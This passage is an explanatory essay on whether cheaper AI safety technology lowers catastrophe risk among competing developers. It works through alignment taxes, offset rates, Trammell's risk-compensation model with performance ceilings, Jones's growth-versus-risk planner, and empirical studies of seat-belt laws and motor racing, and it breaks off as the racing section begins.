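# Does cheaper AI safety technology make competing developers safer?

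## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI safety researchers look for ways to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend and stay under human control. They worry mainly about catastrophe, meaning a disaster that ends the developers' own gains from AI and may harm everyone else as well. A small literature, mostly by economists and AI governance researchers, covers how success in safety research affects the risk of catastrophe. The effect depends on how developers respond. A developer that can now make a given system safer at less cost may build that system and run a smaller risk. It may instead build a more powerful system, or release one sooner, and run much the same risk as before.

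Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with the researcher Robert Trager to build a web app for exploring a model of AI competition, put the problem as a puzzle. Suppose that researchers discover how to align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance. (To align a system is to make it act according to human values.) They tell every relevant company and government. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy some years later are just as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

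In this set-up, the technique works, costs little and isn't secret, so if it fails to make developers safer, the reason must be a change in what they choose to build. Models of that choice differ on how much of the safety gain it offsets, and even on whether risk ends up lower or higher than it began. The same terms also have different meanings in different models, so they need careful definition.

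### Performance, safety technology and the alignment tax

Performance (C) covers how capable a system is, how soon it arrives and how widely its developer deploys it, to the extent that these benefit the developer. The definition has to be this broad because a developer can take more risk without building anything new. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving mode that works only on highways or one that also works on city streets. The software may be identical, but the same level of safety is harder to reach when city streets are included.

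Safety technology (S) is the shared stock of techniques that lowers the chance of catastrophe at a given level of performance. It does not include a developer's own effort, since two companies can know the same techniques and apply them with very different care.

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safe. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. Yudkowsky thought of the tax as time. In *Aligning adds time*, he compared a hurried but responsible project with one that cuts every possible corner, where both have the same ideas and similar computing power. He expected the responsible project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever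 is less. It would therefore take at least three years if the corner-cutting project took two, and at least eight if the corner-cutting project took six.

Christiano used the idea in a 2019 talk, shared in the post *AI alignment landscape*. He divided the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence (how good a system is at what it does) and coping with AI's effects on the world. He applied the tax to alignment, not competence, as a reader's summary under the post notes. He also distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* sets out. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that people can already align or making existing algorithms easier to align. The puzzle arises with the second approach, because a lower tax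 frees resources that the technique doesn't require a developer to spend on safety.

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax into lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and the delay before deployment. It proposes measuring lost performance as the extra computing power that an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%.

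A single percentage can still mislead, because the tax may change as systems become more capable. *Safety tax functions* therefore treats the tax as a function of capability. This function can describe both a scenario where researchers solve alignment and no longer need to devote resources to safety, and one where developers devote a constant share of their resources to it forever. The two scenarios otherwise look hard to reconcile.

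### Why better safety seems bound to lower risk

The ordinary expectation is that better safety technology means less risk. It is correct if behaviour stays fixed, and a small calculation with the model of Jensen and colleagues shows how much work that condition does. In their model a developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Its safety level s is the odds that it does not cause a catastrophe:

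s = A × X^α ÷ C^θ

Here X is the computing power used for safety, and α determines how quickly safety improves as X increases. A is the productivity of safety spending and represents safety technology. The exponent θ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a large alignment tax.

Take θ = 1 and a developer with s = 9. The odds are nine to one against a catastrophe, which is a risk of 10%. Safety research now doubles A. If the developer changes nothing, s rises to 18 and the risk falls to 1 in 19, or 5.3%. But suppose the developer also doubles its performance while putting the same computing power into safety. Then s returns to 9 and the risk to 10%. This is the puzzle in miniature, with a technique that works exactly as promised. (Whether a developer would want to double its performance is a separate question, and the formula alone cannot settle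 it.)

Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, connects the ordinary expectation with an assumption about who moves first. Suppose a developer settles its performance and its own safety work, and outside researchers then add more safety work. The developer has no chance to respond, so risk must fall. Now let the outside researchers go first. The developer sees what they have achieved and can respond in two ways:

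- It can raise its performance. This is risk compensation: taking more risk because an activity has become safer.
- It can do less safety work of its own because others have done more. This is crowding out.

Trammell thinks both orders of play are partly realistic, because people respond to each other's work but usually with a lag. So a fall in risk soon after a breakthrough is weak evidence about where risk will settle.

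A developer's performance ceiling is the level beyond which more performance is impossible, or not worth its cost even if safety were no concern. A developer at its ceiling cannot usefully turn a safety gain into more performance, though it could still cut back its own safety work.

### Rivals and equilibrium

Competition gives developers a further reason to care about performance. Models of competition use a contest function, a rule that turns rivals' performance levels into chances of winning. Jensen and colleagues use a simple one, in which a developer's chance equals its share of total performance. Two developers with a performance of 100 each have even chances. If one moves to 120, its chance rises to 120 ÷ 220, or about 55%. If the other follows, the chances are even again, and both now run whatever extra risk comes with the higher performance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed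 of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a contest function to arrival dates instead, so a developer improves its odds by arriving earlier than its rivals.

The lead is the gap in capability between the frontrunner and its nearest rival. The same lead can raise the frontrunner's chance of winning by a lot or only a little, depending on the contest function.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. In the example, 100 each is an equilibrium only if neither developer expects to do better at any other performance level, including 120, while its rival stays at 100. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a stricter version for most of its analysis, because its two firms can change speed at any moment. In that version, neither firm can gain by deviating after any possible history of play, including one in which a firm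 has already deviated. Both developers may prefer 100 each to 120 each and still end up in an equilibrium at 120, because neither expects to gain by slowing down alone.

Equilibrium risk is the probability of catastrophe after all developers have adjusted to the technology and to each other. In the puzzle, the technology reduced risk at fixed behaviour, as the engineers promised, but did not reduce equilibrium risk.

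### The offset rate

The offset rate measures the distance between the two. It is the share of the expected risk reduction that changed behaviour uses up:

offset rate = (risk after adjustment − risk at fixed behaviour) ÷ (old risk − risk at fixed behaviour)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a new technique would reduce it to 10% if developers carried on as before. Instead they speed up, and the risk falls only to 16%. Developers' speeding up has cancelled 6 of the expected 10 percentage points of reduction, so the offset rate is 0.6. The rate would be 1 if the risk had stayed at 20%, as in the puzzle, and 1.3 if it had risen to 23%. An offset rate above zero therefore does not by itself count against safety research, because at a rate of 0.6 the risk still falls by 4 percentage points.

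The offset rate covers every change in developers' behaviour, so it includes crowding out as well as risk compensation. It also depends somewhat on how risk is measured. Some authors use cumulative hazard, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of survival, instead of the probability of catastrophe. The choice hardly matters in the example above (59% against 60%), but it matters more at higher risks. If risk would fall from 75% to 50% with behaviour unchanged, but falls only to 65%, the offset rate is 60% in percentage points and 51% in cumulative hazard.

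### Three measures of risk

The word "risk" causes more serious confusion because it can refer to at least three different probabilities. Risk per system deployed is the chance that a given system causes a catastrophe. Risk given that the technology arrives is the chance that a catastrophe follows once somebody has built it. Total risk over a period is the chance of a catastrophe in that time, taking into account that nobody may build the technology, in which case it can do no harm.

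A hypothetical case shows how much they can differ. A dangerous technology has a 50% chance of arriving within some period. If it arrives, companies deploy ten systems, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safety advance then halves the risk per system. Because the technology now looks safer, its chance of arriving in the period rises to 80%, and companies deploy fifteen systems instead of ten.

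| Measure | Before | After, behaviour fixed | After, behaviour changed | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per system deployed | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Risk given that the technology arrives | 18.3% | 9.6% | 14.0% | 0.51 |
| Total risk over the period | 9.1% | 4.8% | 11.2% | 1.47 |

Three honest researchers could look at this case and conclude that the safety advance worked completely, half worked, or backfired. Aviation is a real case where such conclusions could differ. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes in total than there are now. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly lowered the risk per flight.

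Published models differ in which of these probabilities can vary. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers cannot leave the race, so arrival is certain and only the risk given arrival can change. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two states decide in each period whether to build and use the technology or to wait until they understand it better. A safety advance in this model could shorten the wait as well as make the eventual system safer.

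The overall risk also depends on whose systems can cause a catastrophe. Jensen and colleagues work out one version in which every developer may independently cause a catastrophe, and another in which only the winner of the contest can. If two developers each carry a 10% risk, the overall risk is 19% in the first version and 10% in the second.

Total risk also depends on the length of the period. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Gan gives the conversion from hazard rate to total probability. A hazard rate of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Half that rate for twice as long gives the same 11%, so a lower hazard rate does not guarantee lower total risk.

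Slowing down can therefore either reduce danger or add to it, and Gan distinguishes two sources of danger to show why. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it stops when training stops. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it continues as long as the model is in use. Fudenberg and Koh include a danger of this second kind, in which a system too capable for the safety methods of its day keeps creating risk during a pause until those methods catch up.

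The two papers also measure risk over different periods. Gan counts hazard only during a "takeoff period", from the arrival of AI that automates machine learning engineering to the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and assumes that the danger then ends. Fudenberg and Koh bound the probability that disaster occurs by any chosen date. Comparing percentages from the two papers means little unless they cover the same period.

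### Lower risk and higher welfare

Whether people are better off depends on benefits as well as total risk. Commercial flight has caused crashes that would not have happened without aeroplanes, but most people would still rather have it.

The same can hold when developers use a safety gain to improve performance. Suppose a system is worth 100 to its owners and users if all goes well and nothing if there is a catastrophe. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, its expected value is 90. Safety technology then improves, and the developer moves to a system worth 130 with a 12% risk. The expected value rises to 114.4, so owners and users gain even though the risk has gone up. Outsiders may not gain, and if a catastrophe would cost them more than 1,220, the two extra percentage points of risk outweigh the gain of 24.4 and total welfare falls.

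How much of this a developer takes into account depends on its borne share, the fraction of a catastrophe's losses that falls on the developer that causes it. A developer that would lose 50 in a catastrophe with total losses of 1,000 has a borne share of 5%. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their future profits. Gan compares racing labs with labs under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, and warns that this rule is not socially optimal because the joint payoff leaves out benefits to customers and losses that fall outside the labs. A pace of development that suits all the developers together may therefore still be too risky for everybody else.

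## Why one developer may take more risk when safety improves

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* sets out a model in which better safety technology may lead a developer to create more danger, even when it has no rivals to race. Trammell takes no position on how strong this effect is for AI, but he offers a possible example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers, makes AI systems more reliable. It may therefore have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, systems than they otherwise would have.

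### The model and its three cases

The developer deploys a system that either causes a catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The probability of the good outcome, which Trammell calls survival, is

P = e^(−C/S)

where C is performance and S is safety technology. Only the ratio of the two matters. A system with C = 1 and S = 2 has a 61% chance of survival, and so does one with C = 2 and S = 4. At C = 0 survival is certain, however poor the safety technology.

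Trammell measures performance by the benefit it brings the developer, so one more unit of C always adds one unit of benefit. If all goes well, the developer ends up with C + k. A catastrophe leaves it with zero. The constant k is what the developer has with no AI, and therefore what it would lose in a catastrophe compared with having no AI. (It counts only the developer's own losses, which may be a small part of everyone's.) The developer chooses C to maximise its expected value:

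e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

"No AI" (C = 0) can be read as the highest performance that carries no risk of catastrophe. Trammell suggested this reading after a commenter under the post objected that some uses of AI clearly pose no such threat, so a little performance should be free of risk. On this reading, k includes the value of all the AI that is already safe.

To find the best C, consider a small increase in performance. For each unit added, the developer's benefit after survival grows by the proportion 1/(C + k), while its chance of survival shrinks by the proportion 1/S. The developer gains from more performance as long as the first proportion is larger, and stops where they are equal:

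1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

Setting the derivative of the expected value to zero gives the same answer. If S is below k, the formula calls for negative performance, and the best the developer can do is C = 0. If S is above k, putting C = S − k into the survival formula gives

P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

The sign of k now decides what better safety technology does.

| Safety technology | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 |
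|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | C = 2, survival 14% | C = 1, survival 37% | C = 0, survival 100% |
| S = 2 | C = 3, survival 22% | C = 2, survival 37% | C = 1, survival 61% |
| S = 4 | C = 5, survival 29% | C = 4, survival 37% | C = 3, survival 47% |

With k = 0, the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe. Its performance rises in proportion to S, an offset rate of 1, so the probability of survival stays at e^(−1), or 37%, however much researchers improve safety.

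When k is above zero, the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. Trammell considers this the more typical case, and here better safety technology lowers the chance of survival. With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would cut the risk of catastrophe from 39% to 22% if the developer kept its performance at 1. Instead, the developer raises its performance to 3 and the risk rises to 53%, an offset rate of about 1.8. The offset rate is undefined for the step from S = 1 to S = 2, because at S = 1 the developer builds nothing and there is no risk to reduce.

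Better safety technology raises survival only when k is below zero, meaning the developer thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe. Even then, for k = −1, the extra risk the developer takes cancels about three quarters of the expected gain between S = 2 and S = 4.

Doubling safety technology S halves the survival lost to extra performance, so under the stopping rule the developer raises performance C until C + k has doubled. If k is zero, C also doubles. If k is 1 and C starts at 1, C + k has to rise from 2 to 4, so C triples. Performance has then grown faster than safety technology, and survival falls.

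The developer with a lot to lose (k = 1) has the best chance of survival in every row of the table. Poor safety technology deters it from building at all. At S = 0.01, even a system with a performance of 0.1 would leave it about one chance in 22,000 of survival. Better technology removes that deterrent, so the developer takes more risk. By its own standards it is right to do so, because its expected value rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4.

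### Safety work as a subsidy for performance

Trammell explains the result with a shopper who divides a fixed budget between carrots and potatoes. The government wants people to eat more carrots, so it pays for better carrot-farming technology, and the price of carrots falls. The shopper probably won't buy fewer carrots, but her potato purchases could rise or fall. If the two vegetables are much the same to her, she switches to the cheaper one and buys fewer potatoes. If she likes a certain ratio of carrot to potato in her stew, she spends some of her savings on potatoes and buys more. In an intermediate case, where her satisfaction equals her carrots multiplied by her potatoes, she buys more carrots and exactly as many potatoes as before.

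In the AI model, performance (C) takes the place of carrots and the chance of survival (P) takes the place of potatoes. When S doubles, the developer can have twice the performance at the same chance of survival, as if the price of carrots had halved. With k = 0, it maximizes P × C, so it takes more performance and leaves its chance of survival unchanged. With k = 1, it maximizes P × C + P. The added P makes survival valuable even without performance, so the developer can forgo performance when it adds a lot of risk, and shifts from survival towards performance when it adds less.

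On this view, subsidising better safety technology is the way to get more performance. Anyone who wants a better chance of survival has to ask whether a given piece of safety work instead reduces how much performance a developer must give up to get it.

The answer depends partly on the survival formula. Trammell shows that the price interpretation holds for any formula in which an improvement lets the developer multiply its performance by a fixed factor and keep the same chance of survival. One such formula is P = S ÷ (C + S), which is the odds formula of Jensen and colleagues with their exponent θ set to 1. Under this formula, the developer behaves more extremely. It builds nothing while S is below k, and wants as much performance as it can get once S is above k.

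Other formulas weaken the effect. In reply to the comment about harmless uses of AI, Trammell tried P = 1 − C²/S, in which the first steps in performance add very little risk. With k = 0, survival is again constant, but at two thirds instead of 37%. With k = 1, survival is 89% when S is 1, 80% when S is 5 and 75% when S is 16. Better safety technology still lowers survival, but much less and more gradually. The exact percentages in the table above therefore deserve little weight.

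Trammell also gives a more general reason to expect this pattern. At zero performance, survival is already certain, so better safety technology can't make it more likely. It can help only at higher levels of performance, so over at least some range its benefit must grow as performance rises. Better safety technology therefore tends to give a developer more reason to increase performance.

This still leaves room for improvements that help most at moderate performance and hardly at all beyond it. Return to the developer with k = 1 and S = 2, which has chosen C = 1 and a 61% chance of survival, and compare three new techniques:

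- One doubles S for every possible system. The developer moves up to C = 3, and survival falls to 47%.
- Another doubles S only for systems with a performance of 1 or less. A more powerful system would get no benefit from it, so the developer stays where it is and survival rises to 78%.
- A technique that works only up to a performance of 0.5 does better still. The developer cuts its performance from 1 to 0.5 to make use of it, and survival rises to 88%.

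So a technique that stops working on more capable systems can be the one that lowers risk most, though engineers would normally count this limit as a defect. But the developer has to know where the technique stops working. Trammell therefore suggests looking for ways to make a medium-capability system that was going to be deployed anyway much safer, without doing the same for a more capable system that the developer is holding back over safety fears.

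He doesn't treat this as decisive. One consideration on the other side is crowding out. Developers have strong reasons to do safety work on the systems they are about to deploy, so outsiders who work on those systems may replace work that would have happened anyway. This is less of a problem for work on systems that are years away.

### What changes when performance has a ceiling

So far the developer has faced no limit on performance and could always gain by adding more. Trammell considers this the model's most serious restriction, because more performance also costs more.

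Suppose the ceiling is C = 1, with k = 1 as before. The developer still builds nothing until S passes 1, then raises its performance in step with S until it reaches the ceiling at S = 2. After that, it can't raise performance any further, so each improvement in safety technology increases its chance of survival.

| Safety technology | Survival, no ceiling | Survival, ceiling at C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
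| S = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| S = 2 | 61% | 61% |
| S = 4 | 47% | 78% |
| S = 20 | 39% | 95% |

As safety technology improves, the chance of survival now falls at first and then rises. Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical when performance has a ceiling and k is positive. Aviation followed the same pattern. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four problems that could cause alignment work to increase large-scale risks from AI. According to Trammell, the paper calls risk compensation "the dangerous valley problem", which fits the U-shape.

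Survival stops falling and starts to rise when S equals the ceiling plus k. A higher ceiling makes this valley wider and deeper. If the ceiling were 9 instead of 1, survival would keep falling until S = 10, where it would be 41%. Improving safety from S = 2 to S = 4 would therefore raise survival for a developer with a ceiling of 1 but lower it for one with a ceiling of 9.

A legal limit on performance would cap C. Trammell mentions a policy that raises S and caps C together as one way to get more safety without the developer compensating by raising C. With C capped at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 increases the probability of survival from 61% to 78%, even if the developer would have preferred to raise C to 3.

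Trammell points out that the sharp corner at the bottom of the U is unrealistic. It arises because the developer uses all safety improvements for performance up to the ceiling and none beyond it. In practice the benefits of performance would level off gradually. Suppose that c measures capability, and that the developer's benefit after survival is 1 + 2c − c², which rises from 1 and flattens out at 2 when c = 1. If the probability of survival is e^(−c/S), values for S of 0.5, 1.5, 4 and 10 give survival of 100%, 75%, 83% and 91%. The U is now shallower, with a rounded bottom. The developer also keeps raising capability as safety improves, from 0.76 at S = 4 to 0.90 at S = 10. This is closer to Trammell's intuition about flying, that making planes 1% safer wouldn't make pilots 1% more careless but might make them slightly more careless.

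### How far away the ceiling might be

A model built for a different purpose gives some idea of how much depends on the ceiling. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but adds a constant risk of human extinction each year it runs. The decision belongs to a planner who maximizes the whole population's expected welfare, so greed and rivalry play no part. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times annual consumption per person, or roughly $250,000 against $40,000.

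He first assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each year of 10% growth adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. The planner's problem then has the same form as Trammell's. S is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, and k is 6. At a yearly risk of 2%, S is 5, below k, so the planner leaves the AI off. At a yearly risk of 1%, S is 10, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times as high, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.

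Jones also tries a welfare function with an upper limit, so that even infinite consumption would raise welfare only about a sixth above its present level. With this function and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

| Yearly risk while the AI runs | Total risk, unlimited welfare | Total risk, limited welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 33% | 4% |
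| 0.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 3% |

The upper two rows are Jones's results, and the lower two follow from his formulas. He presents 2% and 1% as invented figures for how dangerous AI might be, not as the risk before and after a safety advance. But a technique that halved the yearly risk would move the planner from one row to the next. In both columns, the first halving raises total risk from zero. With limited welfare, total risk never goes far above 5% and later falls.

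The column for unlimited welfare also shows how hard that premise is to sustain. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the planner would run the AI for 940 years, with 10% growth every year. Compensation can be strong over a shorter range without growth like that, but the prediction that risk keeps rising as safety improves depends on it.

Even if the value of consumption is limited, the ceiling may not be close, because AI could bring other benefits. In a second model by Jones, the planner accepts or rejects an AI that carries a single, immediate extinction risk. With the same limited welfare function, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% if the AI only raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the planner accepts up to 29%. If a safety advance cut the risk from 35% to 25%, the planner would still reject the first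 AI but would now accept the second.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post that extends Jones's work, adds a pause for safety research. Six months without AI lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and in every case considered, the planner then runs the AI for longer than it would have without the pause. The post also lets the economy grow by 2% a year while the AI is off, which makes life without AI more attractive and the planner more careful. In one case, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37.

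### The objection that developers are not holding back

If the ceiling matters this much, we need to know how close developers are to it. Trammell illustrates this by comparing heroin with alcohol. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable but much less widely used, presumably because it is so dangerous, so its use is far below what it would be if it were harmless. Trammell thinks that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people than alcohol does, which is also more than heroin kills today. This thought experiment isn't based on data, but it shows when compensation could be more than complete. He suspects that distance from the ceiling also explains why compensation seems stronger in motor racing than in ordinary driving.

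In a comment under *Notes on risk compensation*, one reader argued that AI is different because compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that safety concerns must be holding people back a lot. The reader saw no such restraint among AI developers and thought there might never be any. If developers go as fast as they can until AI brings either disaster or great success, safety work can't make them speed up, so it only makes the outcome safer.

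The model supports this reasoning. With k = 1 and a performance ceiling of 1, a developer at S = 4 already has all the performance it wants. Its performance stays at 1 when S doubles, so survival rises from 78% to 88%. With a ceiling of 9, the developer at S = 4 limits its performance to 3 because of the danger. Doubling S leads it to raise performance to 7, and survival falls from 47% to 42%.

However, the objection fits less well with the rest of the model. A developer that understands the risk and has k = 1 proceeds without restraint only when safety technology is good enough to justify it. A developer that does so with poor safety technology must have another reason, such as pressure from rivals, a mistaken view of the danger, or a belief that life without AI is hardly better than catastrophe. If that reason went away, the developer would show restraint again, and could then respond to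 better safety technology by taking more risk.

The reader accepted that developers might show restraint in the future and that earlier safety work might then weaken that restraint, but still expected much of the work to help. When developers disagree about how large the risk is, the one that expects the least danger is likely to press ahead. Much technical safety work gives people a shared understanding of how high the risk is with various safety measures in place, which makes it less likely that one developer's estimate will be far below the others'. Such work could reduce risk even where improving S alone would backfire.

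Trammell largely agreed. He replied that he didn't know enough about AI to say whether compensation was a big problem there, and that he had edited his introduction to say so. He guessed that developers were showing little restraint, but that there was a good chance this would change. Systems that could bring enormous benefits if they worked, but also carried a large risk of catastrophe, would give developers a reason to stop well short of their ceiling. If most safety work already improved people's understanding of risk, as evaluations of dangerous capabilities do, he saw the concern about compensation as a reason to keep it that way.

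*Notes on risk compensation* dates from May 2024, and the amount of restraint developers show can change as systems become more dangerous. Restraint is still a useful condition because people can look for it. A developer that delays or limits a system because of safety fears has room to take more risk when those fears ease, while one that already releases everything as soon as it is ready has little.

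Trammell also thinks compensation is usually only partial in practice. When researchers measure attempts to make systems safer, they mostly find that the attempts help at least somewhat. If developers and other users were always far below their ceilings, most safety work in history would have done harm, which is hard to believe.

### What the developer can still change, and when

The model also has the developer choose last, which makes compensation most likely. If the developer with k = 1 has already deployed its system at S = 2, and outside researchers then raise S to 4, the chance of survival rises from 61% to 78%. It falls to 47% only if the developer can choose again. But a developer that expects S to be 4 by the time the danger arrives can compensate in advance by planning for a performance of 3 from the start.

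Trammell keeps the developer's own safety work out of the main model to isolate risk compensation, so any backfire in the tables above comes from higher performance alone. Crowding out, in which the developer does less safety work because outsiders do more, would be an additional loss. Suppose a developer at its ceiling of C = 1 wants S to be 4, because beyond that point another unit of safety work costs it more than the gain in survival is worth. If outsiders contribute nothing, it does all 4 units itself. If they contribute 1, it does 3, and if they contribute 3, it does 1. Survival is 78% each time. The offset rate is 1, even though the developer builds the same system in each case and only spends less on safety.

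Crowding out and risk compensation therefore need different remedies. A cap on performance prevents risk compensation, but it wouldn't help with this developer, which doesn't want to exceed the cap. Outsiders could overcome the crowding out by supplying more than 4 units, or by doing safety work that the developer wouldn't have done itself. The "full steam ahead" objection also applies only to risk compensation, because a developer that shows no restraint in performance can still cut its safety budget when others do the work.

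Both responses take time. Researchers have to learn what others have achieved, managers have to change their plans, and more powerful systems take a while to build. This delay can determine whether safety work lowers total risk. Suppose that AI systems create a hazard rate of 1% a year, and a new technique halves it. Developers carry on as before for five years, then raise performance until the hazard rate reaches 1.3%. Over the first ten years, the total risk of catastrophe is 8.6%, compared with 9.5% without the technique. Over twenty years, it is 19.7%, compared with 18.1%. The technique lowers total risk only if the dangerous period ends within a little more than thirteen years.

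Trammell therefore recommends safety work in areas where developers would take a long time to compensate by taking more risk. How long they take depends on what they must do to improve performance. A developer that would have to design and train a new system may need years. One that has already finished a more capable system, but is withholding it for safety reasons, can respond to a safety breakthrough as soon as it decides to release that system.

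## What studies of drivers and racers found

In the model of a single developer, the offset rate can be anywhere from zero to well above 1, so its usual size has to be measured. Economists have tried to measure it on roads and racetracks, where safety devices are introduced on known dates and crashes are common enough to count.

### Car safety rules and the people outside the car

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the effects. His most confident conclusion, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found fewer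 deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians and motorcyclists. If the rules would otherwise have saved lives and total deaths didn't fall, the offset rate was about 1.

That total combines deaths inside the car with deaths outside it. A padded instrument panel does nothing for pedestrians, so their risk stays the same if drivers behave as before. If drivers become less careful, pedestrians face more risk without any added protection. Later researchers therefore used deaths outside the car to test whether drivers had become less careful.

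In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) was more cautious about driver behaviour, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". The caution makes sense, because an unchanged death rate could also mean that the devices worked less well than engineers had expected.

Robertson (1977) pointed out in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman related trends in published death figures to economic and other variables. The result of this method depends heavily on the estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. If that estimate is too low, effective rules look useless.

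Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and adjusted for vehicle type and age. Cars subject to the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman had found. Robertson estimated about 37,000 fewer deaths in total. But the owners of regulated cars may have been more careful, and adjusting for vehicle type and age wouldn't fully account for that.

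Other economists found partial offsetting or almost none. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some compensation in national data over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Peltzman's model therefore produced an offset rate of about 1 or about 0, depending on the data.

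### Seat-belt laws

American states introduced seat-belt laws at different times, which allows a better test. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They used survey data on belt use, and deaths per mile driven for people in cars and for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

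Comparing states can be misleading because people are more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous. Belt use and deaths can therefore both be high in the same places, even if belts save lives and nobody drives differently when wearing one. Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected the whole country. They then used only the changes in belt use that came from the laws. They argued that when a state passed its law depended more on politics and crowded legislative calendars than on death rates.

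"Primary" seat-belt laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. "Secondary" laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping them for another offence, raised it by about 11.

| Change in deaths per mile when belt use rises by 10% | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing states with each other | +1.1% | +1.6% |
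| Comparing each state with itself | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only changes caused by the laws | −1.3% | −0.4% |

The first row appears to show strong compensation, but the effect disappears in the second. Cohen and Einav think the bias in the first row also explains some earlier findings of compensation. In the third row, the change for people outside cars isn't statistically significant.

The best estimate is that drivers didn't compensate at all, but the data don't rule out substantial compensation. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from a fall of 2.8% to a rise of 2.0%. If the true figure was a 2.0% rise, and careless driving endangered people inside and outside cars equally, then belts alone would have cut occupant deaths by 3.3%, and worse driving would have reduced that gain to the observed 1.3%. The offset rate for occupants would then be about 0.6.

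In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 8% after states adopted primary laws. The rise disappeared in another version, and they could not explain it. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data, and the rise was no longer statistically significant. Primary laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars, and most estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed a statistically significant rise in deaths outside cars after a state moved from secondary to primary enforcement, which they call consistent with risk compensation.

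Some researchers have inferred compensation when a device seems to save fewer lives than engineers expected. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) calls this kind of evidence indirect, and seat belts show why it is risky. The federal government expected to save 5,536 lives a year by raising belt use from 68% to 90%, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. If the government's figure were the true saving at fixed behaviour, the offset rate would be between 0.46 and 0.73. But Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to how the government estimated the effectiveness of belts. A gap could also arise because cautious people, who probably had fewer crashes to begin with, are more likely to obey a new belt law. Neither explanation requires anyone to drive worse. Still, *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* used better data, from reports on individual accidents, and did find support for compensation.

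### Stock cars and Formula One

Racing avoids many of the problems with road data. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organisation, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*. Sobel said in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that racing appealed to them because they could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars became safer.

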